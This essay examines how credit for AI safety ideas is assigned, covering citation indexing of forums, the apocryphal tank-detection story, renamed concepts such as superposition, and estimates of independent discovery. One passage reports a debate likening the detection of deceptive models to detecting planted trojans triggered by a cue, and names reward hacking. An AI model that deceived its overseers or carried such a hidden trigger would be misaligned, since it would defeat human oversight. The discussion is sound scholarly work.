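Many alignment analogies first appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, sites that citation indexes were not built for. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist mainly of scholarly articles and ask for references in a separate section, as formal entries "without free-form commentary." Forum posts usually credit earlier posts with links mid-sentence. An index may therefore omit a post, or include it but miss the works it credits.

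*Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, complains that neither forum had an easy way to produce an academic citation, unlike the mathematics site MathOverflow. In the discussion, Branwen explains that adding a few machine-readable labels, such as title, author and date, was enough to get his own site into Google Scholar. Google Scholar's coverage of forums has been uneven. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, which concerns a related forum for effective altruists, could not tell whether it indexed every post or only some.

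Citation indexes omit even some formal publications. Web of Science, a commercial index, lacked 11.6 percent of the highly cited engineering and computer science documents in a Google Scholar list, according to *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018). Across all fields, documents were usually missing because the index did not yet cover the journal or conference. This matters for machine learning, where much of the important work appears at conferences.

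For this reason, it is better to read the papers than to rely on an index's citation counts. Langosco and colleagues, for example, cite forum posts in their paper, whether or not an index counts those citations. Indexes can also misdate ideas. If a 2016 post becomes a 2019 paper and an index lists only the paper, the idea looks three years newer than it is.

### The neural network and the tanks

A famous story about a neural network goes roughly like this. The US Army wants a program that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorts even the photographs they held back for testing. Then the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network learned to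 recognize the weather.

This would be a clear case of shortcut learning, and alignment writers have found it useful. Yudkowsky told the story in 2008, and again in several book chapters, to explain a basic problem with learning from examples. He wrote that he had seen several versions but had never found the original source, and he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact."

Branwen noticed that Yudkowsky cited only a secondary source, and he and several others searched for the primary one for more than five years without success. He then collected every version he could find and arranged them by decade. The earliest printed version he quotes is from a 1992 essay by the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without the word "legend", so readers would take it as fact. The book's 1972 edition does not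 include the story. A BBC documentary had included a similar story in 1991, and one man remembers hearing it in 1984, with pigeons instead of a neural network.

Versions of the tank story differ on nearly everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network responds to clouds, shadows, the time of day or film processing. When a version gives a source, it is a fairly recent one such as Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further.

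Jeff Kaufman also looked for the source, in *Detecting Tanks*. He found a set of tank images that seemed a likely origin, then ruled it out because the 1992 essay was older. A LessWrong discussion, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, also gives 1992 as the earliest date. The three searches reached the same result but were not independent. Kaufman's post grew out of his comments in that discussion, and Branwen credits him with noticing that Dreyfus had dropped the word "legend".

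Two pieces of evidence concern the 1960s. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did build a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper about it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure. The other evidence is an email that Edward Fredkin, an early computer vision researcher, sent to Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin remembered a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks. He said he had pointed out that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim.

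Branwen thinks Fredkin's question came to be told as fact as people repeated it, and that Kanal and Randall never corrected the story because the Army had classified their results. This is plausible but partly guesswork. Fredkin didn't name the speaker, so the talk may have been about somebody else's network, and he was writing roughly fifty years later. The evidence against the usual story is stronger, because the versions contradict each other and nobody has found a report of the failure.

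The story later appeared in the main paper on shortcut learning, by Geirhos and colleagues. The paper's introduction lists five terms under which people had already studied parts of the problem. One of them is "the *tank legend*", with a citation to Branwen's page. Branwen investigated the story after Yudkowsky's telling prompted him to, so a reference in a mainstream paper traces back to an alignment writer.

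The chain shows that at least one of the paper's authors knew of the page. It also suggests that Yudkowsky's interest in the story had a small benefit. Without that interest, Branwen might never have investigated, and the paper's authors might have repeated the story as fact, as many others had.

But the chain does not show that alignment writers gave Geirhos and colleagues their question. Their paper cites Branwen's page as background, in a list of five references, and would be almost the same without it. Nor does the paper take its main claim from Branwen. He argues that biased datasets are a real but exaggerated problem and that badly chosen reward functions are more worrying, whereas Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts are everywhere. They date his page to 2011, but it now quotes articles from 2017 and later, so one would need an archived copy to know what they read.

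Alignment writers didn't originate the story. If Fredkin's memory is right, it began as an ordinary technical objection from a computer vision researcher and reached Yudkowsky decades later through lectures, books and gossip. Any credit for suggesting research on shortcuts should go mostly to the people who told the story before Yudkowsky did.

Branwen also mentions a clearer case of influence. In 2017, Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version to motivate Picasso, their tool for showing which parts of an image a network relies on. The quotation is good evidence that the story helped them explain why the tool was needed, and perhaps that it helped inspire the tool. It is weaker evidence that Yudkowsky made a difference, because they could have quoted Dreyfus or a dozen others.

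This failure has happened in real research, even if the Army story is untrue. The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, and the classifier learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich called this "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)." His group found the mistake with a saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that a network responds to. If he already knew the Army story, it didn't prevent the mistake.

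### Drawing conclusions from references

Suppose that a paper which an idea really influenced has a chance $c$ of citing it, and that a paper which it did not influence has a chance $b$ of citing it anyway. A missing reference then multiplies the odds that the paper is independent by

$$\frac{1-b}{1-c},$$

and a reference multiplies the odds of influence by $c/b$.

For a well-known idea, $c$ might be about one half, roughly the rate that Meng and colleagues found for famous discoveries in physics. If we guess that $b$ is one fifth, a missing citation multiplies the odds of independence by only 1.6. For a forum post, $c$ might be one tenth and $b$ one fiftieth, which makes the factor less than 1.1. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence of independence, and almost none if the uncited source is a forum post.

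A citation in the introduction is also weak evidence of influence, because authors often mention well-known work there whether or not they used it. With the first set of guesses, such a citation multiplies the odds of influence by 2.5. A reference in the methods section to a borrowed maze is far stronger evidence, because $b$ is close to zero in that case.

A missing reference is stronger evidence of independent work when $c$ is close to 1. It might be if the authors review the subject thoroughly, cite several related works from the same forum, and have a record of crediting informal sources. If they also say, when asked, that they had never heard of the idea, and their early drafts are consistent with that, it is reasonable to treat their work as independent.

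## Telling a new idea from a new name

Whether two groups working independently made the same discovery depends on how much detail one ignores. Hubinger's imagined maze agent and the network that sorted stars from moons both learned a rule that fitted the training examples and failed afterwards. The prediction and the finding match when described that way, but not if the prediction was about pursuing a wrong goal, because a network that labels pictures isn't pursuing anything.

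People who want to credit alignment writers may prefer the looser description, but it makes the writers' predictions look less original as well as more successful. If the idea covers any rule that fits the training data and fails later, then Edward Fredkin had it in the 1960s, when (if he remembered correctly) he asked whether a network had learned to detect tanks or only sunshine.

### Co-discoverers who disagreed

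The conservation of energy is a standard example of simultaneous discovery. Several scientists are usually said to have come up with the principle more or less independently between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that they had said different things, and that each had grasped parts of an idea that physicists put together only later.

Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, show that the differences were large. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, argued in 1824 that a steam engine works rather like a water mill. He thought heat was a fluid that did work by falling from a hot body to a cold one, and that the engine used up none of it. James Joule argued in the 1840s that motion literally turns into heat and heat into motion. He measured the rate of exchange and found that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much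 work as 890 pounds could do by falling one foot. Carnot's published theory can't include such a rate, because in it the engine doesn't turn heat into work.

Both men thought something was conserved, but they disagreed about what. Carnot's unpublished manuscripts indicate that he later changed his mind, so his claim to the discovery depends on whether private notes count. William Grove, a Welsh scientist, showed audiences a chain in which light caused a chemical reaction, which produced electricity and then magnetism, heat and movement. This is good evidence that one force can produce another, but it doesn't show that the total stays the same.

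*Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, expands Kuhn's list of pioneers from 12 to 20 and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. If that is right, the pioneers in this famous case of independent discovery did not work very independently, and it is unclear whether they all discovered the same thing.

Economists have had a similar argument. Historians usually credit Menger, Jevons and Walras with independently discovering marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of something. In 1934 J. R. Hicks complained that anyone who read the three closely would feel "a little resentment" at seeing them grouped together.

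### Central messages and passing remarks

One way to judge whether two writers had the same idea is to compare what each was mainly trying to say. Patinkin (1982), in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, used this approach to decide whether anyone had reached John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment before Keynes did. The main candidates were the Polish economist Michal Kalecki and the Stockholm School, a group of Swedish economists. Patinkin argued that they had mostly worked on different problems from Keynes, and that anything they wrote about the same problem was not part of their central message.

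This test is sensible because people who realize a claim is important usually build on it. It also helps with the evolution analogy. Singh and colleagues compared training with evolution in 2010, but their main point was that proxies can be useful, so they did not have the warning people later drew from the comparison.

*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that Patinkin's test is too narrow. Some German economists anticipated Keynesian theories and applied them before Keynes's book came out, then rejected parts of the book when it appeared. They hardly count under the test because their central message differed from Keynes's. The objection seems fair. Emphasis is good evidence of what an author understood and what readers were likely to notice, but a specific prediction still counts as one if it appears in a footnote.

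The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made the case for strictness in a 1916 speech: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." He had just said that Aristotle came very near to the idea of a logical variable without grasping it, and he thought that coming near to a theory was a very different achievement from knowing how to apply it. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, points out that people misread the line as a complaint that the wrong people get the credit, which is nearly the opposite of what Whitehead meant.

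Early versions of an idea are also much easier to spot once the later idea is known. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes how scientists often publish an idea that nobody notices until someone else finds the publication or makes the same discovery. A historian looking for such texts already knows the later idea, and so may read more into them than their first readers could have. Fredkin's question about sunshine was an objection to one experiment with two photographs, though it now looks like an early statement of shortcut learning. It helps to ask whether someone who had read only the earlier text could have worked out the later claim.

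People can also repeat an idea for a long time without developing it. Merton gives the theory of multiple discovery as an example. Comte, Engels and Einstein, among others, had noticed that scientists often make the same discovery independently, but the theory had hardly advanced since it was first proposed.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have names for two mistakes in matching names to ideas. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) explains that the jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. Wikipedia cites discussions of these errors from 1904 and 1927, and gives grit and persistence as examples of overlapping traits. The jingle fallacy is also common, and many psychologists use "anxiety" for both anxiety and fear, although research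 consistently finds that they have different causes.

A century later, there was still no standard way to deal with these fallacies, according to the 2024 conference talk *Uncovering jingle and jangle fallacies*. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using language models to map which psychological concepts overlap.

Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, tried something similar with the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. Psychologists have called the pair unconscious and conscious, automatic and controlled, and System 1 and System 2, among other names. Güss and Powell first swapped different pairs of terms into a sentence about human thinking and judged that its meaning stayed the same. They then used a language model to turn a definition of each term into a list of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were,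 with 1 as the maximum score. Scores between terms for the same kind of thinking ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, and 90 percent were above 0.80. They concluded that these terms describe much the same thing.

The conclusion is plausible for most of the terms, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Güss and Powell did not compare the definitions of fast thinking with those of slow thinking, because texts about one usually discuss the other. Without that comparison, we don't know what score two different ideas from this literature would get. If fast and slow thinking also scored 0.85, the high scores would show only that all the definitions are about thinking.

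The paper also treats Immanuel Kant's distinction between knowledge that depends on experience and knowledge that doesn't as an early version of the theory. This looks like a mistake. Kant thought that 7 + 5 = 12 was knowledge independent of experience, which would put it on the slow side, but most adults know the answer instantly. The researchers seem to have merged two different ideas while trying to show that many names referred to the same one.

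Scientists may have several reasons for giving an existing idea a new name. Sometimes the science has changed, or the old word misses a subtlety. But researchers also gain recognition from a term that others associate with them. Psychologists call this the toothbrush problem, because researchers treat theories like toothbrushes and don't want to use anyone else's.

### Three questions

These cases suggest a test for a concept that may be only a new name:

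1. Can each concept be defined in terms of the other?
2. Does the new concept predict anything that the old one does not?
3. Did the new concept lead anyone to run a different experiment?

Two terms name the same concept only if each can be defined using the other. A square can be defined as a kind of rectangle, but a rectangle can't be defined as a kind of square, so "square" is a narrower concept and not just another name. The question about predictions concerns a concept's content, and it is the one that separates Joule from Carnot, while the question about experiments concerns the concept's history. A concept might predict something new that nobody ever tests, or a new name alone might lead someone to run an experiment that nobody had thought of under the old one. For assigning credit, new predictions are evidence of originality, and new experiments are evidence of influence.

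"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are easy to recognize as two names for one idea, because people define them in the same way. Underspecification is more than a new name for shortcut learning. It predicts that equally good models will have different defects, which led researchers to run a different experiment. It is harder to say whether goal misgeneralization is only distribution shift, or whether "regressional Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, adds anything to its older statistical equivalents.

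### Superposition and disentanglement

In 2023 Stephen Casper, himself an AI safety researcher, accused interpretability researchers in AI safety of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" work from outside their community. He said he had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Researchers in the safety community called these neurons "polysemantic" in 2020 and used "superposition" for the way a network packs several features into the same neurons. But mainstream researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012 and developed methods for disentangling them. He pointed out that the 2020 article mentioned this work only in passing, without a citation.

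A representation can be entangled without being in superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent two quantities, $a$ and $b$. If the first neuron carries $a+b$ and the second carries $a-b$, the representation is entangled, because each neuron mixes both quantities. But no information is lost, since half the sum of the two neurons is $a$ and half their difference is $b$.

Superposition is the idea that a network can represent *more* features than it has neurons. Picture the two neurons as the two axes of a flat page, and three features as arrows of length 1 on it, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at full strength, each of the other two gets a false reading of

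$$\cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2},$$

which the network can discard by treating negative readings as zero. When two features are on at once, however, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, two or more will be on together 50 percent of the time. If each is on 5 percent of the time, this happens less than 1 percent of the time.

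By the three questions, superposition is a new idea, not just a new name for entanglement. Superposition implies entanglement, because three features can't share two neurons without some mixing, but the example with $a$ and $b$ has entanglement without superposition. Superposition also predicts that networks will pack in more features when those features are rare. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data and varying how rare the features were, and found roughly that pattern.

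The answer is less favorable if we compare the later work with a different predecessor. Casper also cites Thorpe, who in 1989 described how a representation can hold more concepts than it has dimensions and called it "distributed coding". In 2016, Arora and colleagues used both "polysemous" and "superposition" when writing about words with several meanings. Compared with that work, the basic definition of superposition isn't new, and the later researchers' best claim to originality is their experiments on when superposition occurs. "Polysemantic" has an even weaker claim to being a new idea, because neurons that respond to several things are roughly what one would expect in an entangled representation.

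Casper's criticism was mostly of articles from 2017 and 2020, and he granted that the 2022 work discussed its predecessors much more thoroughly.

### Program synthesis and trojans

Casper's charge is weaker for program synthesis, the field concerned with generating programs automatically, for instance from examples of inputs and outputs. Safety researchers often try to explain a network by working out what algorithm it runs. Casper argued that producing such an explanation amounts to writing a program, so they faced a problem that program synthesis researchers had studied for years and knew to be hard.

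Writing a program that does a task overlaps with explaining how a network does it, but the two are not the same. Two programs can sort a list in different ways and give identical results. Either would satisfy someone who wants a program that sorts, but at most one explains how a particular network sorts. Casper partly anticipated this when he said that explanations based on a network's structure are more like translating between programming languages. A commenter asked why he hadn't mentioned reverse engineering software, an analogy the researchers had discussed. He replied that the researchers had used it as an analogy but had not taken methods from it.

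This looks more like overlooked related work than an old idea with a new name. The comparison was still useful, because it gave a reason to expect that explaining small networks by hand would not scale to large ones. Another commenter thought the connection was "possible but far from obvious" and that calling it reinventing or renaming was "far too strong". They also defended work on toy problems, which has often led to theories that help with real ones.

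Casper also argued that detecting deception in a model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behavior that someone plants through the training data and that a particular cue triggers. He acknowledged that deception, unlike a trojan, would usually arise without anyone planting it. Someone building a detector may be able to ignore this difference, but it matters a great deal for credit, because alignment writers predicted that deception would arise by itself, and a planted trojan can't confirm that prediction. A commenter doubted that the problems are so similar even for detectors, since deception need not involve wildly different behavior when a cue appears.

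### Is renaming useful?

Some of Casper's critics defended renaming. One thought it was not necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper replied that the different terms had confused and limited him personally. He also said that disentanglement research had produced useful methods for building networks that are easier to understand, while the safety community had not, and asked what anyone had gained from two vocabularies. The critic answered that different groups in a field normally have different vocabularies, and that two people who publish on the same concept are rarely doing the same technical work. The critic added that reinventing and even "outright renaming" help a field to progress.

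Merton gives the critics some support. Discoveries can get lost in the mass of published research, so a repeated discovery is more likely to reach the people who can use it. But researchers can repeat an idea and still cite the earlier version. Readers who know only the new name will miss the older methods and their known problems.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give an example of that harm in *Mechanistic?*. They quote the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov, who complained that one safety paper ignored about five years of work on its topic. They say the missed work included direct precedents and improved baselines, the existing methods that a new one should have to beat.

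### "Mechanistic interpretability"

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe how the name "mechanistic interpretability" came to divide researchers who were doing similar work. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it in 2020, when most interpretability research was about images and the dominant method was to highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. He wanted to distinguish this from his own attempts to work out the network's internal algorithm, which was a real difference in computer vision.

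In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of those models since about 2016, with many of the same aims and methods, so the name now distinguished two communities more than two approaches. The newcomers had often joined from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly published on forums and blogs that the older group didn't read. Popular introductory guides often began their accounts of the field in 2021 or 2022.

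As a result, "mechanistic interpretability" now has at least four meanings. Strictly, it means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network. More loosely, it means any study of a network's internals. It can also mean whatever one particular community produces, or all interpretability research. This is jingle, the use of one name for several things. There was also jangle, because the two communities had different names for much the same work. In a popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited with it. The newer community has also taken up versions of the pixel-highlighting methods that the name once excluded.

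Some of the work under the new name was original. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. Earlier researchers had described what individual heads do, and the newer group found that heads can work in pairs. In the text "ABABA", for example, a pair can locate an earlier "A" and predict the "B" that followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this went beyond the earlier work, but they also describe the newer group's goals and methods as a direct continuation of the existing field. So the work under the new name deserves credit for a new result, but not for a new approach to language models.

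### Names that mislead and names that help

A name can also make a claim look better supported than it is. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized machine learning researchers for choosing technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "curiosity". A reader may conclude that a program is curious when the researchers have shown only that it earns points for reaching unfamiliar states.

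Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has made the same complaint about his own field's vocabulary. "Reward" suggests something a trained system wants, but in training it is a number that determines how the algorithm adjusts the system. The word can make it seem settled that the system ends up wanting that number, which is a separate question. Replacing such a term with a dull description can show whether the argument still works. This is especially useful for analogies, which tend to supply vivid names that can make a vague prediction seem more specific than it was.

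But a new name can help if it collects findings that people had not connected. Muller's *A Mertonian Toolkit* quotes the opening of Robert Merton's 1936 essay, which says that nearly everyone in the history of social thought had touched on the unanticipated consequences of deliberate action. They had used so many different terms that nobody had recognized it as a single problem and studied it systematically. Merton's phrase gave people a way to look for the same pattern in religion, economics and technology, though it added no new fact about society.

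The term "shortcut learning" may have similarly connected separate problems in machine learning. Dietterich's insect classifier relied on bubbles, and the pneumonia detector relied on a hospital's metal tokens. Without a common term, a doctor would have had little reason to read about insects. If the term leads the doctor to borrow Dietterich's method of checking which parts of an image the network uses, it has been useful, regardless of who first had the idea.

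Such benefits are hard to measure, because a new name often comes with money and people. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic interpretability community with making the whole field popular, and say that many older researchers adopted the label to show they were engaging with the newcomers. But that community also had millions of dollars in grants from charities connected to effective altruism, and perhaps the same money would have attracted nearly as many students under the old name.

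## Estimating when others would have found it

To estimate how much sooner an analogy led to a result, we need some idea of when someone else would have reached it. One clue is how often researchers independently make the same discovery. If this happens with nearly every discovery, most discoverers were probably only a little ahead of someone else.

### Lists of duplicate discoveries

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. Most of the duplicates came within the same decade (Writing for Your Life, *A collection of existing parts*). Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place, regardless of who the inventor was (AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*). By 1961 Merton had collected 264 cases, though some accounts, including *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*,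 give 261.

We can't use these lists to estimate how common duplication is, because they leave out everything that had only one discoverer. 148 duplicates would be strong evidence of inevitability if the period produced 200 important inventions, but weak evidence if it produced 20,000. The lists also overrepresent famous discoveries, since historians look hardest for rivals to people like Newton and Darwin.

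Merton worried more about the opposite bias. He argued that many apparently solitary discoveries were really duplicates that publication had cut short.

The psychologist Dean Simonton instead counted the discoverers in each case. In the late 1970s he examined 579 duplicated discoveries and argued that chance explains much of the pattern. The historian Derek de Solla Price had illustrated the idea in 1963 with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. Some apples are picked by several people and others by none. The table compares the numbers expected by chance with Merton's cases.

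| Discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |

Many discoveries have been made independently by two people, but the count falls steeply for three or more. If the state of knowledge made discoveries inevitable, few would be made by only two people and many by five or six. The steep fall fits a model in which each discovery has many possible discoverers, each with a small chance of success. In this model, more discoveries are made by one person than by several independently, and more than a third of possible discoveries are never made.

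The first two rows of the table are extrapolations that nobody can check. The model also predicts only about four cases with five or more discoverers, but Merton counted at least 14. Some discoveries were probably much easier to make than others, and a mixture of near-certain and very unlikely discoveries could produce a similar table.

### Papers that scientists cite together

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, found a way to look for duplicate discoveries without starting from famous names. If two papers appear at about the same time and later papers keep citing them side by side, the citing scientists probably credit both with the same finding. Bikard's program searched reference data for such pairs and found several hundred simultaneous discoveries.

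INSEAD Knowledge calls these "idea twins" and describes a long and sometimes fierce debate about what counts as one. Bikard's method leaves that judgment to scientists who know the subject, which seems better than leaving it to a historian with a theory to defend. But scientists may also cite two papers together because the papers complement each other.

The method also misses rivals who gave up, and papers that came second and attracted few citations. Bikard designed it mainly to compare what happens to the same idea in different places, so it finds good examples of duplication but doesn't measure how often duplication occurs.

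### Races to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, did measure a rate, by choosing a field where duplicates are easy to recognize. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and each protein has essentially one correct shape. Before publishing, they must deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until about the time of publication.

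Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams had deposited the same structure before any rival's became public. These teams could not have copied each other's deposits, and none had given up. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 percent.

They also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated a 27 percent chance of being beaten by a competitor between submission and publication. In the database, the rate was 3 percent. Researchers' impressions that "everyone was about to find this" may therefore be badly wrong, at least in this field.

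The 5 percent figure covers only teams that had nearly finished. It leaves out anyone who was a year behind and stopped, so it understates how many discoveries would soon have had a second discoverer. It also may not apply to machine learning, where questions are more open-ended and researchers share drafts more freely. In another survey by Hill and Stein, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication.

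Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often discoveries are duplicated, and concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas people know will be big, but less so for the rest. This would explain why duplication looks normal in lists of famous cases and rare in a count of all protein structures.

### Discoverers without rivals

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for the opposite of Merton's list, examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. He thought researchers who hope to make a large difference should learn from those. One of his suggestions was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and had none of the core ideas.

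Someone objected that a lone discoverer might have been only slightly ahead of others. Once a discovery is published, rivals have little reason to finish their own work, so the record would look much the same whether the next person was one year behind Shannon or thirty. The objector added that physicists and engineers may have accepted Einstein's and Shannon's work because their fields were ready for it. Einstein later said that special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905."

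If everyone in a small field says they were not close to a result, that is some evidence that others wouldn't have found it soon. But they may be saying so to be gracious, and they don't know what their students would have worked out a year later. A lost discovery would be better evidence. If someone finds a dead mathematician's proof in an antique shop after 40 years and it is still a major advance, nobody else managed it in the meantime.

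Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar results. Since hardly anyone had read Mendel's paper, it could not have discouraged many rivals from doing the same work, so the 34-year gap is a fairly good measure of how long others took to reach the same results.

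But the same neglect meant that Mendel's discovery changed little, even though it came 34 years early. Biologists did without his laws until 1900, and after that they could have learned them from the three botanists. This makes the evidence awkward to use, because the wait for a second discovery is easiest to measure when nobody read about the first, which is also when the first deserves the least but-for credit.

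### A simple estimate

Most findings have neither a hidden database nor a forgotten monk, so a rougher method has to do. Suppose that independent reports of a finding arrive at a steady rate of $r$ per year. (This $r$ counts reports. It is not the value per year, $r(t)$, in the earlier formula for credit.) The expected wait for the next report is then

$$\frac{1}{r},$$

and the chance of no report at all in $t$ years is

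$$e^{-rt}.$$

For example, three reports in six years give $r = 3/6 = 0.5$ per year. The expected wait is two years, and the chance of waiting five years without a report is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8 percent. We get the same result by treating each day as a separate draw with about a 0.5/365 chance of a report, then multiplying the chances of no report across all 1,825 days. Price's apples follow the same formula with $rt = 1$, so 37 percent of them stay on the tree.

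Three reports are too few to estimate $r$ precisely. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 per year, so the expected wait could be anywhere from eight months to nearly ten years.

The estimate also depends on whether we count the first report. If we want to know what would have happened without it, only the other two are evidence. Two reports in six years give $r = 1/3$, an expected wait of three years and a 19 percent chance of no report in five years.

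### What distorts the rate

The rate of discovery may not be steady. The three reports that followed Mendel's all came in 1900. If each had been equally likely to come in any of the 34 years, the chance of all three coming in the same year would have been less than one in a thousand. By 1900, biologists had learned much more about cells and were taking more interest in breeding experiments. The three reports were also not completely independent, since de Vries's paper led Correns to publish sooner.

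Some shared influence is normal. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) describes discoveries as products of a community whose members constantly exchange ideas. Credit depends on whether the shared cause would have existed without the analogy. Suppose three groups notice a failure because image classifiers have just become good enough to sell. Other groups would have noticed it too, and the current rate is probably higher than the six-year average. But if all three groups had read the same essay, there might have been no reports without it, and counting them would make an essential essay look unnecessary.

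Early publicity can push the estimate in either direction. It attracts followers, whose reports look independent until someone traces their origins, and it discourages rivals. Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a protein structure when a competitor published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit after collecting their data than teams whose competitors published first but after they had deposited. They also tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, so someone counting duplicates might easily mistake the resulting papers for different discoveries.

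The opposite mistake is to treat different findings as the same, as Kuhn thought historians had done with the conservation of energy. If only two of the three reports concern the same failure, and one of those two is the report we are imagining was never written, only one remains and the expected wait is six years instead of two.

Averages over many findings can also mislead. A 3 percent chance of losing a race during a wait of about four months implies roughly 0.09 rival reports a year, or an average wait of eleven years for one to appear. But if one protein in ten attracts all the competition, the rate for that protein is about 0.9 a year, so a rival report will appear in a little over a year on average, and none will appear for the other nine.

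### Why machine learning failures may not stay hidden for long

In Hill and Stein's model of how scientists choose projects, in *Race to the Bottom*, the projects with the highest scientific potential draw the most competitors. Similarly, a failure in a commercial AI system draws attention because it costs money. If a hospital buys a pneumonia detector that doesn't work on its patients, the staff will probably find out, even if none of them has ever thought about analogies to genies or evolution. The seller then has a reason to look for the cause but may not publish what it finds, so commercial cost probably raises the rate of discovery more than the rate of published reports.

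Public benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models, make failures easier to study. Anyone can download the same images and trained network, change the backgrounds and see how the results change. Benchmarks can also focus many people on one problem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) cites SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, as an example of how a clear task and fixed data can reorganize a research area around measurable progress. But a benchmark can delay a discovery if its test images have the same defect as its training images and everyone is satisfied with the scores.

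The expected wait is longer when fewer people are looking. If each of 200 people has a 1 percent chance per year of finding and reporting a failure, $r$ is 2 and the expected wait is six months. With ten people, it is ten years. *Novelty Requires Explanation* (2018) describes an example from a small field, test-case reduction, which means shrinking an input that makes a program fail. Its author guesses that he did 1 to 5 percent of all the work ever done on the subject, so he finds it not very surprising that he discovered new things about it.

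All this applies to failures that people can already observe. If a prediction is about systems that nobody has built, customers can't report the failure, researchers can't measure it on a benchmark, and perhaps only a handful of people are thinking about it. The rate of independent discovery may stay close to zero for years and then jump when such systems appear. An analogy can give researchers the longest head start on predictions of this kind, though the head start may be worth little if nobody can act on it.

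### Language models that have read only old texts

The rate model needs several reports of a finding, and many findings have only one or two. Some researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. These models might provide another kind of evidence. If one can produce a later idea, that idea could be derived from what people had already written.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an ambitious test of whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

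In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether it could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Their first experiment instead measured how improbable the model rated the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. This improbability increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

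A rise in a model's surprise at later events is only weak evidence of what it could have predicted. Lüshi-1840 is a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) compared the model's surprise at later events with a modern model's and found an increase, but other models of old Chinese text showed one too, whether or not their training text ended in 1840. Some of the increase may therefore come from the style or subject of the later text.

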